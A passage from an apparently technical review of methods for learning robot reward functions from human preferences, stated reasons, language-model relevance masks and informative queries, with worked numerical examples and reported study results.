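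| Place | 0.830 | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.940 |

Hwang and colleagues compare the results from using a quarter of the reasons with the single-task results, an improvement from 0.540 to 0.783 on picking and from 0.830 to 0.940 on placing. The second column is a fairer baseline because it uses the same two tasks. Against that baseline, the gain on picking is 0.183 instead of 0.243, which is still large. It is less surprising that a quarter of the reasons was nearly enough, since every reason was the same sentence. Training with 16 paraphrases raised picking accuracy slightly, to 0.867.

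With four tasks the gains were smaller, and on pulling the accuracy fell from 0.907 to 0.860. The results were much clearer with camera images, where reasons raised accuracy over the four tasks from 0.533 to 0.960 on picking and from 0.587 to 0.980 on pulling. The inequality version did almost as well with images, but with numerical inputs it was little better than comparisons alone.

Most of the improvement came from the consistency loss. Without it, average accuracy on swapped colours in the two-task setting fell from 0.872 to 0.726, and removing the ratio regulariser as well made almost no further difference. A baseline adapted from Peng and colleagues' method, which rewarded agreement with the reason but did not restrict the rest of the embedding, helped only slightly with numerical inputs. Adding a reason to the training data is evidently not enough if the network can still predict the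 choice from colour.

The researchers also tested whether reasons carry over to a new task in Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They trained on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it beyond a wall, then tested on picking and placing without a wall. Guessing would score 0.5 on the new task. Accuracy rose modestly, from 0.547 with comparisons alone to 0.663 with the equality version and 0.627 with the inequality version.

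In another Meta-World test, the background colour matched the preferred behaviour during training, and the researchers then reversed this pairing. This time there were several possible reasons, and the inequality version did best, scoring 0.793 on pushing and 0.900 on pushing past a wall, compared with 0.367 and 0.227 for comparisons alone.

Better rewards also led to better behaviour. Hwang and colleagues used the learned rewards to score recorded trajectories, then trained policies on the scored trajectories. When the cube colours were swapped, policies trained with rewards learned from reasons succeeded more often than those trained with rewards learned from comparisons alone, especially on picking and pulling. On new tasks they performed up to twice as well.

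A program, not a person, supplied all of these reasons. For the cubes, it attached the reason to the comparisons. In Meta-World, it calculated how much each component of the true reward favoured the preferred trajectory and picked one at random as the reason, with larger contributions more likely to be picked. Because the reasons always came from the true reward, the experiments show what a learner can do with good reasons. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect.

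### Whether people know their own reasons

Psychologists have disputed for decades whether people can report why they chose something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977. People chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and people instead cited differences they thought they saw between the pairs.

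Both the choices and the stated reasons in this experiment could mislead a reward learner. A reward fitted only to the choices would favor stockings on the right, a preference that presumably none of the participants would endorse. Using a participant's stated reason could steer the learner away from position, even though position influenced the choice. But because the stockings were identical, the learner would then be trying to reward a difference that didn't exist.

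In Wu's own study, fifty people each chose the better of two AI responses in 20 comparisons. In four of these, they then had to justify the response they had rejected, which the next page labelled as their choice. They did not object to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One person compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then called the one they had rejected "specific and accurate", although it describes Lucifer as a planet.

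The study shows that a fluent reason is poor evidence that the recorded choice is right. If a label is wrong and the person invents a reason to match, ReCouPLe would train the reward to explain the wrong choice by the invented reason. The study does not show that 91 per cent of ordinary reasons are false. The comparisons may have been close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time. Some people also wrote justifications that fitted their original choice, and the study counted anyone who noticed the swap but said nothing as not detecting it.

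There is also good evidence that people often know what drove their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to the choices. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

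Participants might have worked out their weights by remembering what they chose. To test this, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so people seem to have some knowledge of their own choices that others can't infer from watching. But individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured explained who was accurate.

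The conditions also favoured accurate reports. Every attribute was on the screen, the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and participants described how they made 100 choices instead of explaining one. About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but accuracy remained high without these people. Across the studies, a weighted sum of all the attributes best fitted the choices of only 40 per cent of participants. The others used shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute. Basu and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both assume that the reward is a weighted sum.

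Asking how much the laptop, the mat and the cup's tilt each matter is closer to the conditions Morris and colleagues studied, while asking an owner to explain, in their own words, a single choice between two long videos is closer to Wu's. In either case, the robot can check the answer by moving the laptop off the mat and offering another choice. An owner who said that only the laptop matters should then choose the route that avoids it, even if that route crosses the mat.

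## Turning instructions into relevance masks

When an owner says "stay away from the laptop", the robot has to work out which of its measurements the sentence refers to. A language model can do this because its training text contains a lot of information about which objects matter in which tasks. It produces a relevance mask, with a one for each part of the raw state that may affect the reward and a zero for the rest. The owner says one sentence instead of answering a question about every feature, but the language model then fills in whatever the sentence leaves unspecified.

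### From a sentence to a list of objects

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses such a list to simplify a robot's camera images. Its method, LGA, converts an image into the names of objects and colours. GPT-4 then answers a yes-or-no question about each name, such as whether the target of the command could be a bowl. An image editor sets the pixels of relevant objects to one and all other pixels to zero, and the robot learns to imitate demonstrations from these simplified images. In simulated tasks with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures, robots trained this way needed fewer demonstrations than robots trained on the full images.

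LGA fails when the command leaves out something the person cares about. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) therefore looks for pairs of demonstrations that differ in ways the command does not explain. In one test, the command was to throw away a can. A person steered a walking robot around a drill on the floor but took the direct route when the object was a shirt. Given the differences between the two scenes, GPT-4 suggests preferences that could explain the detour, such as avoiding electronics, and assigns each a probability. The robot later avoided a laptop, although no demonstration had included one.

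The robot asks the person if the probabilities are too evenly spread, meaning that their entropy, −Σ p log p, is above 1.0. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33, so the robot goes ahead without asking, while four equally likely favourite foods give 1.39, so it asks. In nine simulated tasks where the robot never asked, using the inferred preferences tended to improve on LGA, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four.

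Both methods train a robot to imitate. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to rewards. Its method, ALGAE, gives GPT-4o a demonstration and the best trajectory under the robot's current reward. GPT-4o names one feature that explains the difference and writes code to compute it, then maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning sets the feature's weight. The cycle repeats until the robot's trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

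ALGAE's reward for avoiding a laptop scored 0.93 after the laptop moved, on a scale from the worst possible trajectory (0) to the best (1). A reward learned from the raw state scored 0.38, and one built on features that GPT-4o listed without access to the demonstration scored 0.54. For distance from a person, however, ALGAE scored 0.53, the same as a reward whose features and weights both came from GPT-4o. ALGAE also used the true features to decide when to stop, which a robot in a home could not do.

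### The masking loss

*Masked IRL*, by Hwang and colleagues, uses the mask to constrain the reward itself. Every demonstration comes with an instruction ℓ, and a single network r(s | ℓ) learns the rewards for many preferences. The language model T5 encodes the instruction, and the encoding rescales and shifts each measurement before the network computes a reward.

This alone does not stop the network from using irrelevant measurements, so GPT-4o also receives the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers in the raw state. These numbers give the hand's position (three) and rotation (nine), the person's position (three), the laptop's position (three) and the table's height (one). For "stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop and assigns zero to everything else.

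The masking loss penalises any change in reward when a masked-out number changes:

L_mask = E Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

Here mⱼ is the mask's entry for number j, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with a random amount between 0 and 1 added only to number j. The sums run over the states of a trajectory and the numbers in each state, and E averages over the demonstrations. The full objective is L_IRL + λL_mask, where L_IRL is the usual maximum entropy loss and λ sets the strength of the constraint.

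The desk mat example shows what this adds. Let the only inputs be the distances x and z from the laptop and the mat, and let the mask be (1, 0). The random amount averages 0.5, so the masking loss is |θ₂|/2 per state. That is 0 for the laptop reward (1, 0), 0.5 for the mat reward (0, 1) and 1 for the weights (3, −2). All three fit the training data equally well, so the masking loss decides between them and favours the laptop. (ReCouPLe's rationales do a similar job, but as directions in the network's internal representation.)

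A mask over measurements constrains the reward less than a mask over features. To avoid the laptop, the robot needs to know where its hand is, so the mask has to keep the hand's position. The reward can then penalise the hand for being where the laptop usually stands, regardless of where the laptop actually is, without using any masked-out measurement. Only demonstrations with the laptop in different places rule this out. Hwang and colleagues generated their demonstrations from 20 arrangements of the objects.

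### When the mask drops something important

A simpler way to apply a mask is to set the masked-out numbers to zero before the network receives them. The two approaches differ most when the mask is wrong.

Suppose the owner says "stay close to the table" and the mask gives the hand's height a zero. (A sample mask in the appendix of *Masked IRL* keeps the table's height and drops the hand's, which would be exactly this mistake, though the sample may only illustrate the format.) Let h be the hand's height in tens of centimetres and let the reward be −wh. In each demonstration, the owner takes a low route with h = 1 when a high route with h = 3 was available. Treating each route as a single state, the reward predicts the low route with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2w)). With N demonstrations, the objective is

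J(w) = N log(1 + exp(−2w)) + λw/2

because the published formula sums the first loss over demonstrations and averages the second. Setting λ to 10, the value used in the simulations, and minimising J gives these probabilities for the low route:

| Demonstrations | Height set to zero | Height penalised by the masking loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.975 |

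If the height is always zero, the two routes look identical and no amount of data helps. Training with the masking loss produces the same error with five demonstrations, but more data gradually outweighs the mask.

Evidence can do this only if no permitted measurement explains the demonstrations equally well. Suppose the mask drops the laptop and keeps the mat. The penalty is now |θ₁|/2, so training settles on the mat reward (0, 1), and more demonstrations from the old scenes won't correct this. The mask can therefore help or harm most where the demonstrations are least informative.

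### Working out what "stay away" refers to

People often leave out the object they mean in an instruction. Hwang and colleagues fill it in by giving GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same start and goal. Suppose the shortest path passes 5 centimetres from the laptop and 60 from the person, while the demonstration passes 30 centimetres from the laptop and 60 from the person. Only the distance from the laptop has changed, so GPT-5 should return "stay away from the laptop", and GPT-4o makes the mask from that sentence. If the demonstration also took the arm further from the person, GPT-5 could return two commands, and each would become a separate training example.

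The prompt also defines distance from the table as height above it, and distance from the laptop as horizontal distance. A demonstration that rises high above the table and passes over the laptop therefore means "stay away from the table".

Comparing paths can't distinguish the laptop from the mat beneath it. If the mat were on the list of objects, a language model would probably still choose the laptop, but only because people usually worry more about laptops.

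### How well the masks worked

The simulated preferences used five features: distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the mug's orientation. Each feature could be sought, avoided or ignored, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences after excluding the case where all five are ignored. The researchers trained on 40 of these preferences, then briefly on 30 new ones, and tested whether the learned reward gave the better of two trajectories a higher score in new arrangements of the objects.

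*Masked IRL* matched or beat the same kind of network trained without masks, and reached comparable accuracy with up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. Setting numbers to zero also worked well when the masks were correct, but it did poorly with GPT-4o's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, as one would expect from the example with the hand's height.

The researchers tested ambiguous instructions with six simple preferences: being near or far from the table, the laptop or the person. The instructions omitted either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). GPT-5 made an average of 1.12 suggestions for each instruction and demonstration, and these included the right command 76.4 per cent of the time. The next table compares the resulting masks with the true ones. Precision is the share of the kept numbers that were relevant, recall is the share of the relevant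 numbers that the mask kept, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

With clear instructions, the masks never dropped a relevant number, though they kept some irrelevant ones. This is the safer error, since keeping an irrelevant number leaves the network as free to use it as it would be without a mask. Clarification removed many irrelevant numbers but lowered recall slightly, perhaps because a wrong guess about the object produces a mask that drops the right object's numbers. The perfect recall with clear instructions was also measured on only six preferences, each with one feature. The poor results from zeroing suggest that GPT-4o did drop relevant numbers when instructions were more complicated.

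Masks made from clarified instructions gave the best rewards on preferences absent from training, with an average accuracy 21.4 per cent higher than a network given ambiguous instructions and no masks. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of GPT-5's five rounds of answers.

They then tested the method on a real robot arm. Two experts guided it by hand to give 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. Compared with the network without masks, regret was 59.4 per cent lower with true masks and 44.8 per cent lower with GPT-4o's, so the imperfect masks kept about three quarters of the benefit. No untrained people took part, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with the way ordinary owners talk.

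### Softer masks and longer lists

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use a mask to interpret physical corrections. When a person pushes the arm or turns the steering wheel and says something at the same time, a language model marks the features the remark is about. In the simplest version, feature i's weight then changes by

α(rᵢ + ε)ΔΦᵢ

where ΔΦᵢ is the correction's effect on the feature, rᵢ is the mask's entry, α is a step size and ε is a small constant. Suppose a push adds 2 units to the distance from both the laptop and the mat, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. If the mask keeps only the laptop, its weight rises by 0.202 and the mat's by 0.002. A feature that the mask wrongly drops can still recover, but about a hundred times more slowly.

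The value of this mask varied a lot between tasks. In a simulated arm task, it reduced the error in the weights only from 0.102 to 0.100. In a driving scene with a traffic cone and a puddle, it reduced the error from 0.59 to 0.30. The full method adds a second language model, which estimates how far each weight should move and how clearly the remark supports the change. With this addition, the error fell to 0.044 in the arm task and 0.076 in the driving scene, so knowing which features matter can evidently leave much of the error uncorrected. In a driving-simulator study with 15 non-experts, the full method also learned more accurate weights than corrections alone (p = 0.040) or language alone (p = 0.015).

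A mask also can't supply a feature that is missing from the list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, from October 2026, introduces FLEX, a method that combines masking with two other edits. After each correction, GPT-4o can add a missing feature, broaden a narrow one (for example, from "laptop" to "electronic") and mask irrelevant ones. In simple navigation tasks that needed all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99 out of 1. Masking a long list of features scored 0.83, letting GPT-4o rewrite the list in one step scored 0.78, and ALGAE, which only adds features, scored 0.69.

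In separate trials, FLEX's masking step made the wrong edit in 4 of 105 cases. GPT-4o answered more consistently when asked about one feature at a time than when asked for the whole mask. *Masked IRL* requests all 19 entries at once, so asking about each feature separately might improve its masks with little extra effort. Twelve people also typed corrections to a simulated arm to teach it a preference the researchers had assigned. They rated FLEX as better at understanding their intent than ALGAE (p = 0.006) or masking alone (p = 0.031).

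### Whose concepts fill the gaps

Some mistakes in these experiments come from weak language models. In the LGA study, GPT-4's list of multicoloured textures included plain yellow. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with newer models, and in 2026 Merker and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to filter a list of features before their robot asked people for demonstrations. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, so the published error rates are a poor guide to what a robot could do now.

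Better reasoning, however, does not give a model information about a particular owner's preferences. ALGAE works only when the language model's expectations match the desired behaviour, and FLEX fails when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. If an owner who values an heirloom mat more than an old laptop says only "stay away", a model that relies on common preferences will tend to mark the laptop as relevant and leave out the mat. Broadening has the same weakness, since someone who protects a laptop may not mind the arm passing over a calculator. Peng and colleagues note in their paper on preference-conditioned abstraction that internet text is biased and does not represent people's preferences globally.

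The researchers' own concepts also shape these methods and their evaluation. In *Masked IRL*, the people who wrote the prompt supplied the rules about vertical and horizontal distance. For LGA, three of the authors defined the correct answers, and their list of consonants omitted the letter T, which GPT-4 had included. A high score against such a list shows agreement with the people who wrote it, who may disagree with the user.

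### How a person could check a mask

Few owners could check a mask written as 19 ones and zeros, but most could check a sentence such as "I will consider the hand and the laptop, and ignore the person, the table and the tilt of the cup". The ignored items deserve more attention, because wrongly ignoring something does more damage than wrongly considering it. Hwang and colleagues suggest using human feedback to improve masks but have not tried it.

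In an earlier study of LGA, eighteen people took less time to correct GPT-4's proposed list than to write one themselves (p < 0.001). The study measured their time and the robot's success, but not how many of GPT-4's mistakes they caught, and people may accept a plausible list without reading it closely. In another earlier study, on preference-conditioned abstraction, twelve people found it much less effortful and frustrating to state a preference in words than to edit a list (p < 0.001 for both). A robot could combine both approaches by showing a short summary and letting the owner correct it with another sentence.

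The demonstrations can also reveal some errors in a mask. In the example with the hand's height, a reward that always receives zero for the height gives ten low routes a joint probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. A reward that can use the height can raise this probability close to 1. A gap this large would be a good reason to ask the owner about height. But this check would miss a mask that kept the mat and dropped the laptop, since both rewards would fit the demonstrations equally well.

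## Choosing queries that separate a causal feature from a correlated one

When a reward based on the laptop and a reward based on the desk mat both fit every demonstration, the robot needs new evidence, and it can choose what to ask. A disambiguating query is a question for which the remaining candidate rewards predict different answers.

### How much an answer is worth

Expected information gain turns this principle into a number. Let Q be a question, q the answer and θ the unknown weights:

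I(θ; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − E_θ H(q | θ, Q)

H is entropy, as in the previous section, but here it uses base-2 logarithms, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew the weights, because people don't always choose the better option. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, point out that maximising the difference favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently.

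Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the first weight is for distance from the laptop and the second for distance from the mat. It could show the owner two routes, with the second one unit further from both objects. Under either reward, the owner picks the second route with probability 0.73. The entropy of the owner's answer is therefore 0.84 bits whether or not the robot knows the weights, so the information gain is zero.

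If the second route is instead one unit further from the laptop and one unit closer to the mat, the laptop reward still gives it 0.73, but the mat reward gives it 0.27. The average is 0.5, so the first entropy is 1 bit. The second is still 0.84 bits, so the gain is 0.16 bits.

This gain is small because an owner with weights this small often picks the worse route. With weights of (3, 0) and (0, 3), the two predictions are 0.95 and 0.05, and the gain rises to 0.72 bits. The robot can't make its owner more consistent, but it can ask about routes that differ more. Routes C and D from the earlier example, which differ by 4 units on the laptop and −4 on the mat, give 0.87 bits even with the smaller weights.

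The best question also depends on which candidate rewards are left. Suppose the robot has ruled out the mat reward, leaving the laptop reward and the weights (3, −2), which reward it for approaching the mat. Both candidates rank D above C, so asking about that pair again would give only about 0.01 bits. Route E lies 40 centimetres from the laptop and 10 from the mat, and route F lies 60 from both. Asking about E and F would give 0.66 bits, because the laptop reward ranks F higher and the other candidate ranks E higher.

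### Why a hard question can look like a good one

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) introduced an earlier rule for choosing questions, volume removal, in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They treated the possible weights as a continuous space and generated pairs of car trajectories so that comparing them would rule out as much of that space as possible. In their driving simulator, this found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

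An answer counts against each set of weights to the extent that those weights failed to predict it. The expected amount removed is 1 − Σ P̄(q)², where P̄(q) is the average predicted probability of answer q. For the examples above, the two rules give these scores:

| Difference between the routes (laptop, mat) | Prediction of laptop reward | Prediction of mat reward | Information gain (bits) | Volume removed |
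|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.39 |
| (+1, −1) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| (+1, −1), weights three times as large | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0), identical routes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Volume removal correctly prefers the second pair to the first, but it scores two identical routes just as highly. Any answer to a question about identical routes halves the probability of every set of weights, which removes a lot of volume but leaves the relative probabilities unchanged. Bıyık and colleagues prove that identical options always achieve the maximum score, and argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question usually gets stuck on some other pair.

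Even when the options differ, a question can be too hard to answer. If a robot learns how fast to reach for a plate by halving the range of possible speeds with each question, a person might have to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules in four simulated tasks, with 100 random sets of true weights. Information gain learned faster in all four. They then asked 15 people about a simulated car and tossing robot, and 12 about a real mobile robot with an arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule. People found the information-gain questions easier in every task (p < 0.005) and preferred the driving and tossing learned from them (p < 0.05). None of the tasks contained a planted spurious cue, so the results show that information gain speeds up learning in general, but not that it helps remove a wrong feature.

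The researchers also tried subtracting a penalty from each question's information gain. One version of the penalty is smaller for pairs that differ much more in one feature than in any other, because people may find these easier to interpret. But such pairs can be less informative. Two routes that differ by 4 units on the laptop and not at all on the mat give 0.26 bits, compared with 0.87 for C and D.

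### When the robot has no useful question left

With either rule, the robot can't ask about a contrast that is absent from the available pairs. While the laptop sits at the centre of the mat, the remaining questions have almost no value once the robot knows the sum of the two weights.

A robot might then conclude that it has finished learning. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under their objective, a robot should stop asking when the information from even the best question is less than the penalty for asking it. If the laptop stayed on the mat, the robot would soon reach this point without resolving the ambiguity. The researchers also prove that picking the best single question each time does nearly as well as planning the whole sequence. But the guarantee only compares sequences from the same finite set of questions, and even the best sequence can't separate the laptop from the mat if no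 question in the set does.

A larger pool of trajectories may not help. Bıyık and colleagues drew their simulated questions from 500,000 pairs of trajectories generated with random actions. Random actions can take an arm to many places, but they rarely produce a skilled movement, and they can't separate objects that the arm never touches. In the feeding task of Tien and colleagues, for example, few trajectories went behind the patient's head, where the learned reward failed. Constructing new trajectories, as Sadigh and colleagues did, would help in the feeding task, but in the mat example someone has to change the scene.

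The right explanation may also be missing from the robot's candidates. If the robot has a feature for the mat but not for the laptop, all its candidate rewards concern the mat. It can still calculate information gain, but only about how much the mat matters. If the owner picks the route that avoids the laptop but crosses the mat, the robot can only conclude that the owner made a mistake or doesn't mind the mat. Tien and colleagues expect active questioning to reduce some of the errors they found, but they consider it an open problem how to learn a reward without access to all its causal features.

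### Asking an expert about possible causes

The same idea works for robots that copy actions directly, without learning a reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from a camera inside the car, where it can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's recorded actions very well but fails on the road. The paper also cites an earlier driving experiment in which a network given the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one without them, but on the road it covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions.

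Recorded data alone may not reveal which inputs are causes. One standard test is whether an input still helps predict the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. de Haan and colleagues applied it to Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must climb a hill. The two real causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information, while an irrelevant input added 0.027. The test fails because the previous state and action already determine the current state, so no input adds much.

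Their alternative is to use the expert to determine which inputs are causes. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, and a mask of ones and zeros represents each set.

1. They train a single network on the demonstrations with a new random mask at every step. The network receives the mask and the inputs that the mask keeps, so it learns a policy π_G for every mask G.
2. They let a mixture of these policies, π_mix, act in the simulator and record the states it visits.
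3. They score each state X by how much the policies disagree there: D(X) = E_G KL(π_G(X) ‖ π_mix(X)). KL measures how far one set of action probabilities is from another.
4. They ask the expert what to do in the states with the highest scores.
5. They keep the mask whose policy best matches the expert's answers. To avoid testing every mask, they fit one weight per input and assume that the inputs contribute independently.

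If all masks are equally likely and the expert acts as one of the policies would, D(X) is the expected information gain about the mask. In the driving example, a state with a pedestrian in the road and the brake light off would score high. A policy that relies on the light would keep going while one that relies on the pedestrian would brake, so the expert's answer distinguishes between them.

The researchers tested this on Mountain Car and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, after adding the previous action to the inputs as a spurious cue. Trained policies served as the expert. The method identified the correct causes in both tasks with few queries. DAgger, a standard method that queries the expert on the states a learner visits, without selecting for disagreement, needed hundreds of queries to reach similar performance on Mountain Car and tens of thousands on Hopper.

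The masks only work if each input represents one thing. When the researchers mixed the three Mountain Car inputs together with a random rotation, the score after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. A robot that receives pixels would first need a way to separate the laptop from the mat in the image. For three Atari games, de Haan and colleagues trained an autoencoder to do this kind of separation, but expert queries still didn't help. They suspect that agreeing with an expert is an imperfect measure of playing well. Running the policies and comparing their final scores worked much better, but a robot learning a reward has no such score.

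### A benchmark for confused rewards

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested whether well-chosen comparisons keep a learned reward from using a planted cue. Their benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, has six small grid worlds with three kinds of cue. In three tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Since successful agents stop at the goal, a learned reward may favour calm water. In two other tasks, the goal or the right door is usually in the same place during training. In the last task, the key that the agent should fetch is usually yellow.

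The IMPEC method builds a ranking of trajectories instead of collecting separate comparisons. It picks the recorded trajectory whose place in the ranking would provide the most information about the reward network, then finds that place by asking a person to compare it with trajectories already ranked. Each answer halves the range of possible places, so placing a trajectory in a ranking of 30 takes about five comparisons. The method then infers how the new trajectory compares with all the others, so a few answers produce many training pairs.

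Each method could ask 300 questions in four of the tasks and 600 in the two hardest. The researchers trained a policy on each learned reward and measured its true return, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Random comparisons | Information gain on pairs | Volume removal | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room (water) | 12.90 | 7.33 | 14.66 | 18.13 |
| Moving obstacles (water) | 7.17 | 5.34 | 4.06 | 11.78 |
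| Lava (water) | 8.70 | 13.33 | 9.75 | 17.65 |
| Lava (position) | 3.51 | 3.60 | 4.66 | 7.21 |
| Go to door (position) | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Fetch (colour) | 10.60 | 9.93 | 10.80 | 11.52 |

Choosing pairs by information gain or volume removal was often no better than choosing them at random. IMPEC had the highest average in every task except the door task, where all the methods did badly. But the evidence is fairly weak, because IMPEC's advantage over random comparisons was clear only for lava with a changing goal position (p = 0.01). It was borderline in the three water tasks (p between 0.08 and 0.10) and not significant in the other two.

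Most of the differences came from runs in which the learned reward captured the wrong goal entirely. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice, while random comparisons and information gain on pairs each failed six times. Random comparisons needed 1,500 answers to become as reliable as IMPEC. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, but they count only the 150 comparisons it starts with. IMPEC uses 300 questions in total, so the ratio is five to one.

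One possible reason for the poor results with information gain is that it helps only if the robot is still uncertain about which features matter. Bıyık and colleagues had to learn a few weights on features written in advance. Chen and colleagues estimated uncertainty from ten samples of a neural network's weights. If all ten rewarded calm water, no question would seem to separate calm water from the goal.

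One wrong answer can misplace a trajectory in the ranking, and the method then infers many wrong comparisons from that position. The researchers kept errors rare in their simulated answers and acknowledge that the method may be sensitive to such errors.

### Finding a feature that the person neglected

A robot may also need to ask about a feature that isn't correlated with another one but that nobody demonstrated clearly. Merker and colleagues designed Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying for this case. In their model from the opening section, if distance from the laptop varies widely across demonstrations, the owner could either not care about that distance (weight θᵢ near zero) or have neglected it while demonstrating (consistency βᵢ near zero).

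The method first calculates the variance of each feature across the demonstrations. A large variance is hard to interpret by itself because some features naturally vary more than others. The researchers therefore simulated people who attended to every combination of features, and recorded each feature's variance when the person attended to it and when they didn't. They fitted a chi-squared distribution to each set of variances.

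The robot then compares every possible set of neglected features:

P(set | variances) ∝ P(set) × Π P(σᵢ² | feature i neglected or attended to)

Suppose there are only two features. The observed variance of laptop distance has a likelihood of 1.0 if the owner neglected it and 0.2 if not. For the cup's tilt, the values are 0.3 and 1.5. With equal prior probabilities, the results are:

| Neglected features | Product of likelihoods | Probability |
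|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Laptop | 1.0 × 1.5 = 1.50 | 0.69 |
| Tilt | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Both | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 | 0.14 |

The robot would ask about the laptop. K features form 2ᵏ possible sets, and features that nobody cares about also vary widely, so it helps to shorten the list of features first. For each feature, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a typical person would expect ignoring it to cause a clearly bad outcome.

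This test detects neglected features but can't separate two features that vary together. Distances from the laptop and the mat would have the same variance, but the formula assumes the variances are independent. GPT-5.2 would probably remove the mat from the list, but only as a guess about people in general. The test can also miss a neglected feature that couldn't vary. If the laptop was always at the far edge of the table, every route may have passed it at a similar distance, which would look like careful control.

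### Giving the new demonstrations their own weights

The robot then names the feature, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. The robot assumes that people attended to different things before and after the question. For the original demonstrations, it gives the neglected feature a low β and the others a high one, and it reverses these values for the new demonstrations. It then fits a single set of weights θ to all the demonstrations together.

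Suppose each demonstration is a choice between two routes that differ only in their distance from the laptop, by one unit. The owner takes the further route in five of the ten original demonstrations and three of the four new ones. If the robot treats all 14 alike, the best weight on distance is ln(8/6), or 0.29. If β is 0 for the original ten and 1 for the new four, the best weight is ln(3/1), or 1.10. Under the same rule, a little carelessness about tilt in the new demonstrations hardly changes the weight on the cup's tilt.

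In simulation, a seven-joint robot arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more that focused on whatever the robot asked about. With one neglected feature, the method did better than asking about randomly chosen features in all four cases, and came close to a version that was given the right answer. It also did better with two neglected features, though by varying amounts. The advantage remained after adding four irrelevant objects and the GPT-5.2 filter. These conditions favored the method because the simulated people followed the same model that the robot used to interpret variance.

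Neglecting a feature didn't always harm the robot's behaviour. When the simulated person neglected height above the table, the learned reward already did well before the robot asked any questions, because routes that were good on the other three features also tended to stay low.

### What twelve people did when the robot asked

In the study with a real arm, described in the opening section, each of the twelve participants tried all three methods of requesting demonstrations. With each method, they gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, distance from a person and distance from the laptop.

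| Request | Change in normalised reward | Workload (0 to 100) | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Watching the robot first | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Naming the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature gave a significantly better reward than either alternative (p < 0.001). But this comparison used the separate β values only when the robot had named a feature, because only then was it clear what people were supposed to attend to. When the researchers fitted those demonstrations without the separate values, the reward changed by −0.017, about as bad as in the other two conditions. When they used the separate values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). The benefit therefore came largely from knowing how to interpret the demonstrations, and the study gives only weak evidence that the demonstrations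 themselves were more informative.

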